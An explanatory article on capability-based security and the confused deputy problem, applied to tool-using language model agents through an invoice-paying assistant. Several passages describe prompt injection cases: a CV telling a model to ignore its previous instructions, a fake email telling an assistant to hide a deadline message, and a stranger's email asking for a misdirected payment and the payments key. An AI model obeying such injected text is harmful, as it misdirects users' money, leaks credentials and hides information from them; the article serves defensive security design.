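# Capability-based security and keeping secrets away from untrusted components

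## Background on access control and language model agents

In capability-based security, a program can use a resource, such as a file or a network connection, only by presenting a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and authorises its holder to use it. The idea dates from the 1960s. Most everyday computers instead decide whether to allow a request by checking who made it.

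Capabilities are most useful in systems with untrusted components. A component is untrusted if the argument for the system's security does not assume that it behaves well, even if it does. Such a component often needs to use a secret that the designer does not want it to read, such as the key that authorises a payment. Operating-system designers worked on how to handle untrusted components and how to keep secrets from them decades before large language models existed. Both problems are now more acute because many products contain a language model that reads text from strangers and then chooses what the software does next.

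### Who may do what

*Access Control*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook by Reiher, breaks every access decision into a subject, an object and a mode of access. The subject is the user or running program requesting access, the object is the resource it requests, and the mode is what it would do with that resource, such as read or write. Each permission covers only one mode, so permission to read a file does not include permission to change it.

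The usual way to record permissions is the access control list, which states who may use a resource and how. Reiher gives the example of a program that asks to open a file for reading and writing. The operating system looks up which user the program is running for and searches the file's list for that user. The request fails if the user is missing from the list, or if the user may only read the file, because the program also asked to write. The program supplies only the file's name and the mode, and the operating system gets the user's identity from its own records.

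Reiher compares an access control list to a nightclub bouncer who checks names at the door. Capabilities are like the keys handed out if the club fits a good lock instead.

An administrator can find out who can reach a file by reading that file's access control list, and can withdraw someone's access by deleting their entry. Finding everything a given user can reach is laborious, because the user might appear on any list in the system, yet this is the more urgent question for untrusted software. The entries also usually name people rather than the programs that act for them. Reiher's companion chapter, *Introduction to Operating System Security*, gives the example of a script that someone downloads from an unfamiliar website. Unless the operating system specifically restricts it, the script can do anything its user can do, including wiping the disk.

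### The process as a boundary

The script ordinarily cannot access the memory of a program belonging to somebody else. Each running program, or process, has its own region of memory, and the hardware enforces the separation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version. A special register in the processor holds two numbers, the lowest address the current program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The hardware checks every memory reference against those numbers and blocks any that fall outside the allowed range. Only the supervisor, the core of the operating system, may change the register. An ordinary program can transfer control to the supervisor, but only at an entry point that the supervisor's designers chose. Later machines use more flexible tables for the same purpose.

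A process cannot read a secret held in another process's memory, even if it misbehaves. To have something done with the secret, it must send a request to the process that holds it, which can refuse.

Process isolation depends on the operating system, which can read and alter the memory of every process. A flaw in the operating system therefore undoes the protection for every program running on it. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe the Unix boundary as one between users. A user cannot control another user's processes, but the all-powerful superuser account has access to all of them. Two programs that must be firmly separated should therefore run under different accounts. Process isolation also covers only memory. Whether a process can open a file on disk depends on the file's access list, so isolation does not protect a key in a file that all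 of a user's programs can read.

### Three design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They had no method for building a large system without flaws, and offered the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of the principles recur throughout the later literature.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. A program that prints a calendar, for example, should not be able to send mail. The principle limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. Reiher adds that it applies to benign programs too, because an adversary can exploit an error in one and use whatever surplus access it has.

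*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every resource, each time. Security engineers call the component that does this the reference monitor. The principle requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it calls for caution about reusing the results of earlier checks, which may be out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder describe this problem in a faster design of their own, in which the processor copies a permission from the access control list at first use and relies on the copy afterwards. If the owner then removes the user from the list, the copy still works until something clears it. Reiher observes that many systems ignore complete mediation for speed or convenience.

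*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective parts of a system small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal holes in these parts because ordinary users do not attempt forbidden actions. Finding the holes requires inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. This is the main reason for wanting a small trusted computing base, the set of all parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold.

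Saltzer and Schroeder allowed exceptions to the principles. They treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble, which called for reviewing that part of the design and either accounting for the trouble or showing that it is unimportant.

### Credentials

An operating system records which user each process runs for. A service reached over a network has no such record, so a program that contacts it has to prove its right to be served with a credential, which is a secret such as a password, key or token.

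Many online services use bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as a token that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. In practice the token is a string that the program places in a line at the top of its request. Encryption hides the string from eavesdroppers on the network, but the software that composes the request and the server that receives it can both read it.

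A copied token works as well as the original because the service validates the string, and a thief's request contains the same string as the owner's. Saltzer and Schroeder make the equivalent point about a bank vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of the diamonds. A copied token is arguably worse than a stolen door key, because the owner still has the token and may not notice the theft.

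The standard reduces the harm in two ways. A token can be limited in scope, so that it opens only part of a service, and it can expire, after 3,600 seconds in Jones and Hardt's sample response. Jones and Hardt also discourage putting the token in a web address, because logs are very likely to record it. Tokens leak when they end up in text that someone else later reads, and a language model works only with such text.

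### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the text it can take in at one time, which may include the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened since. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that repeatedly call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file, and the agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes the file.

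The model itself does none of this. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". An ordinary program around the model, the harness, does the work, in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message along with a description of each available tool: its name and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments.
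3. The harness runs the operation, which might be a database query or a file write.
4. The harness sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the result.
5. The harness repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model stops asking for tools.

For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers act as the harness, but the division of labour is the same. "The model sent an email" is shorthand for the model proposing an email and another program sending it.

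In this loop, the model receives a tool's description and results but never its code, so a key used by that code need not appear in the context window. Between steps 2 and 3, ordinary, inspectable software can check the proposed action and decline it. The loop also has a security drawback, because in step 4 whatever the tool fetched becomes part of what the model reads next.

### Prompt injection

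Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that steers the model as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Older software has a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which a database executes part of a web form's input as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing the input through a channel that the database never interprets as commands. A language model has no such channel. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection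 may never be completely fixed. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, gave the same diagnosis at a trade conference in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Developers also can't simply train models to disregard every instruction they come across because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent has to follow some of them, such as the documentation that explains how to use a tool.

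*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models from 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing message instructs the assistant to mark a contract-deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

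Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to provoke. A stranger sending email knows much less. But the figures may also miss some harmful actions, because most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. An agent that did the harmful thing and then mentioned it could count as a failed attack. Even the lowest rate amounts to one success in 200 tries, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

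Dziemian and colleagues find that "capability" and robustness are only weakly related. They use the word in its usual AI sense, meaning how much a model can do, whereas in capability-based security it means an unforgeable reference. A highly capable model may hold no capabilities in the security sense. "Ability" is a safer word for what a model can do.

### An assistant that pays an invoice

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "pay the invoice Acme sent this week". The assistant is an agent with two tools. One searches, reads and sends mail from the user's mailbox. The other makes payments through an online service that requires a bearer token as its key.

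This week's mail includes Acme's real invoice, for 1,240 euros, with Acme's account number. It also includes a message from a stranger, who claims that the payment should go to a different account and asks the assistant to reply with the payments key so that the transfer can go ahead.

The model issues a mailbox search, the harness runs it, and both messages enter the context window beside the user's request. The model then proposes a payment. If it has taken the account number from the stranger's message, the harness still receives a well-formed tool call with an account, an amount and a reference to Acme. Nothing in the call shows which email the account number came from.

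Whether the stranger can get the key depends on where the developer put it. A careless developer might paste it into the model's instructions so that the model can include it with each payment. The key is then in the context window, and the stranger gets it if the model obeys a request to send it in an email reply.

A misdirected payment loses one sum of money and leaves an entry in the user's payment history to dispute. A stolen key can do more harm, because the stranger can use it to make payments from another computer without involving the assistant again, up to whatever limits the service sets, until the key expires or the user cancels it. The two harms also need different defences. A harness that hides the key from the model will still use it to pay the wrong account if nothing else checks the request.

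## What a capability is

The invoice assistant has a mail tool and a payment tool, and only the payment tool needs the payments key. An access control list that names people cannot restrict the key to the payment tool, because both tools run for the same user. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposed attaching permissions to the running program instead, and gave the word "capability" its technical meaning.

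"Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations" describes computers that run many people's jobs at once. Each job has a list, called a C-list, and each entry in the list is a capability. The entry holds a pointer to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the job may do with it, such as read it, read and write it, or execute it. It also records whether the job owns the object and so may delete it or let other jobs use it. To use the object, the program gives the entry's position in the list, such as 4.

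The supervisor keeps the list where the program cannot write to it. A program can specify any position, but position 40 refers to nothing if the list has ten entries, and position 4 refers only to the object the supervisor put there. So a program cannot create a capability for something it has no access to.

*Early Capability Architectures* (Levy, 1984) describes how a programmer could use this design to test unreliable code. A job creates a subordinate job with an empty capability list, then copies in the capabilities the subordinate needs. It can give a copy fewer rights than the original, which is called attenuation. A bug in the new code can damage only the objects that the copied capabilities refer to.

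Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may use the object it names. One way to prevent forgery is to keep capabilities in a protected list. Another, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe, is to add a tag bit to every word of memory. Only special instructions can store a capability and set its tag, and any ordinary write clears the tag. A program can then keep capabilities anywhere in its memory, but tampering with one turns it into plain data. A third way is to make each capability a random string too long to guess.

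*All Caps* (Stark, 2026) points out that a program can use a tagged capability directly and store as many as it likes, while a C-list has a fixed size and requires a lookup. But access is easier to withdraw with a C-list, because the system can delete the entry instead of searching memory for every copy of the capability.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, drew permissions as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object. Here is a matrix for three programs and three files from the invoice example:

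| | Mailbox | Payments key | Payment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool | read, write | | |
| Payment tool | | read | write |
| Audit program | | | read |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. A system that stores the matrix by column attaches an access control list to each file. The payments key's list has one entry, which lets the payment tool read the key. A system that stores the matrix by row attaches a list called a C-list to each program, and each entry in that list is a capability. The payment tool's C-list has two capabilities, one for reading the key and one for writing the log.

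The columns quickly show who can read the key, and the rows what an attacker gains by taking over the payment tool. Both contain the same facts, so the choice between them can seem to be only about how to record them.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. A subject may copy one of its permissions into another subject's row only if that permission has a "copy flag". This lets a programmer give an undebugged program access to a file without letting the program pass that access on. An object's owner may add any permission for that object to any row, and a subject with "control" over another may delete the other's permissions. Two systems with identical tables but different rules could later have very different tables.

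### Four models and seven properties

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces many disputes about capabilities to people using the word for different things. It compares four models. The first, "ACLs as columns", is the ordinary access control list. The second, "capabilities as rows", is the C-list as the access matrix shows it, with no account of how a program uses its entries or passes them on. The third, "capabilities as keys", treats a capability like a door key that its holder can copy and give to anyone.

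The fourth model, "object capabilities", comes from programming. An object is a bundle of data and code that responds to messages, and a capability is a reference to an object. A program can send an object a message only if it holds a reference to that object. Objects can hold references to other objects, so the same object can be a subject in one exchange and a resource in another. Miller and colleagues find that this model describes all the major capability systems and regard it as the true meaning of "capability".

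They then define seven properties that separate the models:

| Property | Test | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Does naming a resource always convey the right to use it? | no, and cannot | unspecified | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can a running program start another that counts as a separate subject? | not in known systems | yes, in known systems | yes | yes |
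| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Does each subject manage its own permissions? | not in known systems | yes, in known systems | yes | yes |
| D. No ambient authority | Must a subject select the authority it uses? | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | Can a resource also act as a subject? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Must X have access to Y to pass Y an authority? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
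| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can the set of resources grow as the system runs? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Properties A, B and C follow from the direction of the references. An access control list belongs to the resource and refers to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource, such as a file path, which gives no permission by itself. A capability belongs to the subject and refers to the resource, so one reference can both name the resource and give permission to use it.

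An access control list also needs names for its subjects, and someone has to keep those names up to date. Administrators can do that for employees, but hardly for processes that start and stop all day, so in practice they put all of a user's processes under one account, which becomes the subject. This is why Miller and colleagues consider least privilege infeasible under ordinary access control lists. Least privilege requires dynamic subject creation (B), so that a user can start one copy of a program with less access than another, and dynamic resource creation (G), so that permissions can cover individual files as they are created and deleted.

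### Why naming and permission belong together

Property D concerns ambient authority, which takes effect without the program choosing it. For example, when a program opens a Unix file by name, the outcome depends on who is running the program. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens by itself for the right person.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference between passing a file's name and passing access to the file with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` the two file names as text. `cp` has to open the files itself, and because the user might type any name, it needs access to every file the user could mean. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other access. On existing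 systems `cat` still runs with all of the user's access, but an operating system could remove the rest and the command would still work.

The same change would suit desktop software. *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) gives the example of a user picking a document from the operating system's Open File dialog. At present the system gives the word processor the document's path as text, and the word processor can ask the system to open any other path. If the system handed over the open file, the user would click the same buttons, but a malicious word processor could ruin only that document. It could not read other files, or send anything over the network unless someone had given it a network connection.

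Properties A and D matter most when a program works for more than one party. Such a program has to keep track of which permission it received for which purpose, and it cannot do this with ambient authority because its permissions are not separate. The standard example is Norm Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a billing file because a customer named that file as the place for its output. With D alone, the compiler could hold one key for billing and accept another from the customer, but a careless compiler might still try every key it has until one fits, and so overwrite the billing file again. Property A prevents this because a customer can name a file only by handing over a capability for it, and the customer has no capability for the billing file.

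Property A (no designation without authority) also implies property D (no ambient authority). Every request has to name the resource it concerns, so if naming a resource always involves presenting a capability, every request specifies the authority it uses.

In the invoice example, an account number is just text, so a stranger can put one in an email. The authority to pay comes separately, from the payments key. If the payment tool instead accepted only references to payees the user had approved, the stranger's account number would have no effect. The model could still pay the wrong approved payee, or pay the right one too much.

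### Delegation

Suppose a program called Alice holds references to Bob, a printing program, and Carol, a document. To have Bob print the document, Alice sends him a message containing her reference to Carol. Under Property F, she can give Bob access to Carol only if she holds both references, because she needs the one to Bob to send the message and the one to Carol to put in it.

A program can also get a reference from its creator when it starts, or by creating an object itself. There is no other way. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path of references connects two groups of objects, no object can connect them later. An engineer can therefore find the most that a program could ever reach by drawing the references as arrows and following them.

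The drawing needs careful reading, because a program can achieve things through other programs. If Alice reads the document and sends Bob the text, Bob learns its contents without holding a reference to it. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for everything it can bring about, including through other programs. The model in the invoice example may have no permission to use the payments key, but it has the authority to pay people if the harness makes every payment the model requests.

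### Revocation

Alice may want to end Bob's access to Carol later. She can arrange this with a pair of small objects called forwarders:

1. Alice creates F and R. F passes every message it receives to R, and R passes it on to Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself.
3. Bob uses F exactly as he would use Carol.
4. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop, and R drops its reference to Carol.

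Bob still holds his reference to F, but it no longer does anything. If Bob had passed it to Ted, Ted loses access too. Alice can also give Bob and Ted separate forwarders and cut off one without the other. This depends on Property E, because the forwarder is running code that stands in for a resource.

David Redell described this method of revocation in 1974. Long chains of forwarders could slow access, so KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, record where a chain leads and go straight there. A more serious limitation is that Alice cannot insert a forwarder after she has given Bob a direct reference to Carol. No method of revocation can take back information Bob has already read.

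### Three disputed claims

"Capability Myths Demolished," by Miller and colleagues, rejects three common beliefs about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access control lists, that they cannot confine a program, and that they cannot be revoked. Each belief is true of some model of capabilities.

The argument that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent rests on the access matrix, because the same permissions can be written as columns (access control lists) or as rows (capabilities). Miller and colleagues reply that a security system also needs rules for changing permissions, and that real systems of the two kinds have different rules. Some of these differences are more a matter of custom than of logic. Lampson allowed individual processes as subjects, so someone could build an access control list system with Property B (dynamic subject creation). Property A (no designation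 without authority) is a stronger point, since no access control list can both name a resource for a program and authorise the program to use it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a tiny programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks permission when a program writes to a memory location. Under the capability rules, it stops a program from ever obtaining a write reference that the program may not use. Both prevent unauthorised writes, but the access control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, and some that they block. For example, suppose a program may write to location 1 but not to location 2, and tries to store a reference to location 2 in location 1. The access control rules allow this because the program never writes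 to location 2. The capability rules block it because the program may not hold that reference. The two models are therefore equivalent as a snapshot of who may do what, but not in running systems with Property A.

The best argument that capabilities cannot confine a program comes from W. E. Boebert in 1984, and Miller and colleagues retell it. In his example, a system has two levels of secrecy, low and high. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, which should stop secrets from flowing down. Alice works at the low level and Bob at the high level, and each level has a memory segment, called Low and High. The system hands out only capabilities that respect these rules. Alice holds a capability to write to Low, and she stores it in Low itself. Bob may read Low, so he reads the capability out of it. He can now copy secrets from High into Low, although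 the system never gave him permission to write there.

Boebert's reasoning is correct for the system he described, in which a capability can travel wherever data can. Miller and colleagues answer that nearly all capability systems have separate permissions for reading data and reading capabilities, so the system can withhold permission to move capabilities between levels. Bob can then read the data in Low, but he cannot obtain a working capability from it. Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber proved in 2000 that a capability system with independent controls on the transfer of data and capabilities can confine programs and enforce the rule against writing to a lower level. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, which are signals sent through, for example, the timing of a program's actions, so their claim concerns only communication through the system's official routes.

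Boebert's conclusion therefore holds when a capability is just a string of bits. The Amoeba operating system used such capabilities, known as password capabilities, but the designers of some other password-capability systems found ways around the problem. The conclusion also holds if capabilities are modeled as keys, since a key holder can give a copy to anyone.

In 1997, Dan Wallach and colleagues raised the related worry that two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without asking the system, so every program that receives a capability has to protect it. Property F only partly addresses this. A designer can keep two programs apart by never connecting them, but many programs are useful only because they are connected to something.

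Once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can take it away from him, not even the resource's owner, and holding it is enough for access. This is the basis for the argument that capabilities can't be revoked. But the owner can instead give Bob a capability to a forwarder, which passes his requests to the resource, and later disable the forwarder so that Bob's capability no longer works. Forwarders need Property E, which the key model lacks, so the argument is correct for capabilities as keys. It is also partly correct for tagged capabilities in hardware, which give a program direct access to memory with no forwarder in between, so revoking one means finding all the copies.

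Access control lists have an advantage that these replies don't address: a file's list shows who can reach it. When capabilities can be freely copied, an administrator who wants to know this has to search every place a copy might be, and forwarders help only a little.

### Borderline cases

Miller and colleagues call Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. A descriptor is the small number that a process receives when it opens a file. It marks a position in a table, much like a C-list, that the operating system keeps for that process. The number identifies the open file and lets the process use it, and a process gains no new access by making up a number. One process can pass a descriptor to another through a Unix socket. The main difference from object capabilities is that an access control list decides who may use the socket, so Property F depends on that list.

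POSIX "capabilities", which Linux uses, are a fixed set of flags that divide the superuser's powers into parts. One of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. The flag does not name a particular file, and the process does not present it when making a request. Despite their name, these flags therefore do not meet the definition of a capability, and they lack Properties A, D and G.

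A secret web link names a document and lets anyone who has the link open it, so it fits the definition of a capability if "unforgeable" includes "impossible to guess". In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Capabilities in production systems*, John Kemp connected Google Docs and Dropbox sharing links with what he called "capability URLs". Such links lack Property F, because people can email one to anybody and a language model that reads one can repeat it in its output. Boebert's argument therefore works against them. The service can easily revoke a link, because every request goes through it.

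A password on its own is not a capability. It usually proves who someone is, and it names no resource. After login, the person's programs can reach everything the account can reach, which is ambient authority. The payments key in the invoice example falls between a password and a capability. It is a bearer token, so whoever holds it may use it, but each payment request names the receiving account separately. It fails the strict definition because the name and the permission arrive by different routes. Some specialists use the word more broadly. In *Comparing capability systems* (2026), another mailing-list discussion, Alan Karp lists OAuth tokens, as random strings, among the ways to build a capability system. Mark Miller answered that the access control model and the way of implementing it are separate questions. That distinction also applies to the web link, since a random string can carry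 a capability and still lack some of the seven properties.

### Capability systems from 1966 to 2026

Within a few years, MIT students were using a system based on Dennis and Van Horn's design, according to Levy. It ran on a small PDP-1 computer with five terminals and used capabilities only for large resources such as tapes and terminals. A group at the University of Chicago began a more ambitious machine in 1967. Its hardware checked a capability on every use of memory and kept capabilities and data in separate registers. The group never finished it, but later designers copied its approach to protecting memory.

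Engineers built several working capability machines in the 1970s and 1980s. The Linux news site LWN reported on a 2025 talk about some of them. The speaker called the Plessey System 250, which the military used to route messages, the first commercial capability system, and also described Cambridge University's CAP computer. The speaker said that looking up every memory access in a C-list had turned out to be slow. *Descriptor-Based Object-Aware Memory Systems* (2025) lists IBM's System/38 as another successful design. Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University, was the first general-purpose system built on object capabilities, according to *Case Study* (2023), a paper on using capabilities to protect Linux on simple processors.

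KeyKOS and EROS later showed that an operating system could provide capabilities and confinement without capability hardware. Miller and colleagues credit both systems, and the programming language E, with all seven properties. The small operating-system core seL4 also controls access through capabilities.

Two more recent projects add capabilities to existing systems. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program enter a "capability mode", in which it cannot open files by path and works with the descriptors it already holds or receives. CHERI extends the processor to replace ordinary memory pointers with tagged capabilities, each recording the range of memory it covers and what the program may do there.

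*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that access control lists remain the usual mechanism. Researchers keep returning to capabilities because they make least privilege easier to achieve, and capabilities are more common than their reputation suggests. Kenton Varda argued in the 2025 discussion that Binder and Mojo are capability systems. Android apps and services use Binder to call one another, and the processes inside the Chrome browser use Mojo for the same purpose. He conceded that successful capability systems often don't use the label and aren't always "pure".

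*Capability Based Redox OS*, presented at FOSDEM 2026, describes how the developers of Redox, an experimental operating system, treat each file descriptor as a reference to a capability in protected memory. Developers have adapted both FreeBSD and Linux to CHERI, but with different programming interfaces, which makes it harder to move software between them. *Portable CHERI OS APIs* (Metzger, 2026) proposes a common extension to the POSIX standard, and Metzger's group has begun to write tests and catalogue the differences.

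*SoK* (USENIX Security 2026), a survey of capability operating systems, finds that after six decades specialists still disagree about what capabilities are for. It offers its own definition and lists open problems in building a pure object-capability system.

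## The confused deputy problem

Norm Hardy's compiler shows what can go wrong when a program gets a resource's name separately from the permission to use it. Writers often simplify the story in a way that hides one of the possible fixes.

### The compiler at Tymshare

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its operating system protected files much as Unix does. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT, and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.

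Tymshare's programmers had extended the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language customers used. The compiler wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file whose name was built into its code. To allow this, the programmers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

The same directory held Tymshare's billing information, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

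Miller and colleagues simplify the story by letting the compiler write to the billing file as part of its job of recording charges. They acknowledge this in a footnote and say the point is the same. In Hardy's version, however, the compiler did not need to write to the billing file. It needed its licence only for the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, but the licence covered the whole directory. A narrower licence would have protected the billing information but not the statistics, because a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file. Hardy notes that a solution without capabilities must protect this file too.

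### Repairs that fell short

Hardy considers three ways the compiler could check the file name it receives, and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but no directory had that name when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to modify the compiler every time Tymshare added one.

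Hardy points out that the output code was correct when written. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence, and noticing this would have required examining every case where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, each clause added to the operating system's rules to let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

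Tymshare then added a system call (a request to the operating system) for "switching hats", which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, so the request would fail if the customer had named the billing file. This solved the compiler's problem, but some other applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were scattered across the system.

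A deputy could also look up whether the customer may write to the named file. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller started, Alan Karp objects that a deputy often should not know what its requester is allowed to do, and that having this knowledge may be illegal under American health-privacy law.

### The capability solution

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file from the start. The customer supplies a capability for the place where the debugging output should go. The compiler writes the statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the customer's, and never handles a file name.

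Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this with Unix file descriptors. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, as the shell does for `cat`.

Before building capability systems, Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. He reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several mechanisms for naming and checking. He gives no measurements, and he had a stake in this claim as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS.

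### The premises of Hardy's argument

Hardy's diagnosis has three premises:

1. The compiler acts with authority from two sources, the customer who runs it and its licence.
2. The compiler refers to files by text names, which carry no permission.
3. The operating system cannot tell which authority the compiler means to use for a request, so it allows the request if either is enough.

It follows that a customer can turn the compiler's licence on any file in SYSX by typing its name.

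The two sources of authority are hard to avoid. Tymshare could have done without its statistics, but most services need some authority of their own while they work for customers, if only to bill them. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as any program that has to manage authority from more than one source, and they don't treat being a deputy as a fault.

Text names contribute to the problem but don't cause it alone. Under the hat-switching scheme, the names were still text, but the attack failed as long as the programmer chose the right hat every time. Capabilities remove that opportunity for error. Karp prefers a definition that emphasizes who chooses the file: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He says people working on AI agent safety often blame excessive permissions or careless input checking instead, and that least privilege has nothing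 to do with the problem. He is right that a compiler with minimal permissions can still be confused, as the statistics file shows. But in Hardy's story, least privilege would have limited the loss to some usage statistics.

The new call let Tymshare's operating system tell the authorities apart, but Tyler Close argues in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that the defect is general. He argues that access control lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the system loses information it needs as requests pass from one program to the next. In Hardy's story, the operating system receives a request from the compiler and has no record of the customer behind it. Close finds the same error in cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it as the visitor's own.

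Hardy's remedies also assume that the compiler's code keeps its purposes separate, although he does not list this as a premise. One part writes statistics and another writes debugging output. The compiler only lacked a way to indicate to the operating system which purpose an operation served, and both the hat-switching call and capabilities provided one.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

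Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. They call a program safe if, for every memory location an attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value there directly. Under their capability rules, Hardy's attack fails because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to the billing file to pass to the compiler.

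Suppose a trusted program copies a value from a location that the attacker can write to into one that the attacker cannot. If the attacker stores 42 in the open location, the program puts 42 in the protected one. The program uses its own reference for its own purpose, and the attacker never supplies one. The attacker also controls the result if the program writes either 41 or 42 depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities alone stop every attack only if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, and they concede that this restriction makes their small language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where each value came from, including values that only influenced a decision, does stop every attack in that language, but the program runs more slowly.

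A ban on all outside influence would also be too strict. The charge for using the compiler should depend on the customer's source code, so the customer should have some influence over the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's input. The invoice assistant needs a similar exception, because the user wants Acme's email to determine how much to pay.

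### Is an agent a confused deputy?

Like Hardy's compiler, the invoice assistant has a privilege that the requester lacks. It can spend the user's money through the payment tool, while the stranger can only send it an email. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, formally defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. If the assistant pays the stranger's account because of the stranger's email, it meets all four, provided an email counts as a request. It also fits Karp's definition, because the stranger chose the account. The payment service is in the same position as Tymshare's operating system, since it receives a valid key and has no record of who picked the payee.

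Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation and a variant of the confused deputy. They observe that a mailbox is both a resource that the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from people who have no authority over the agent. A bearer token covers only the agent's authority, so a check on a tool call also has to consider whether the text that led to the call was entitled to use that authority.

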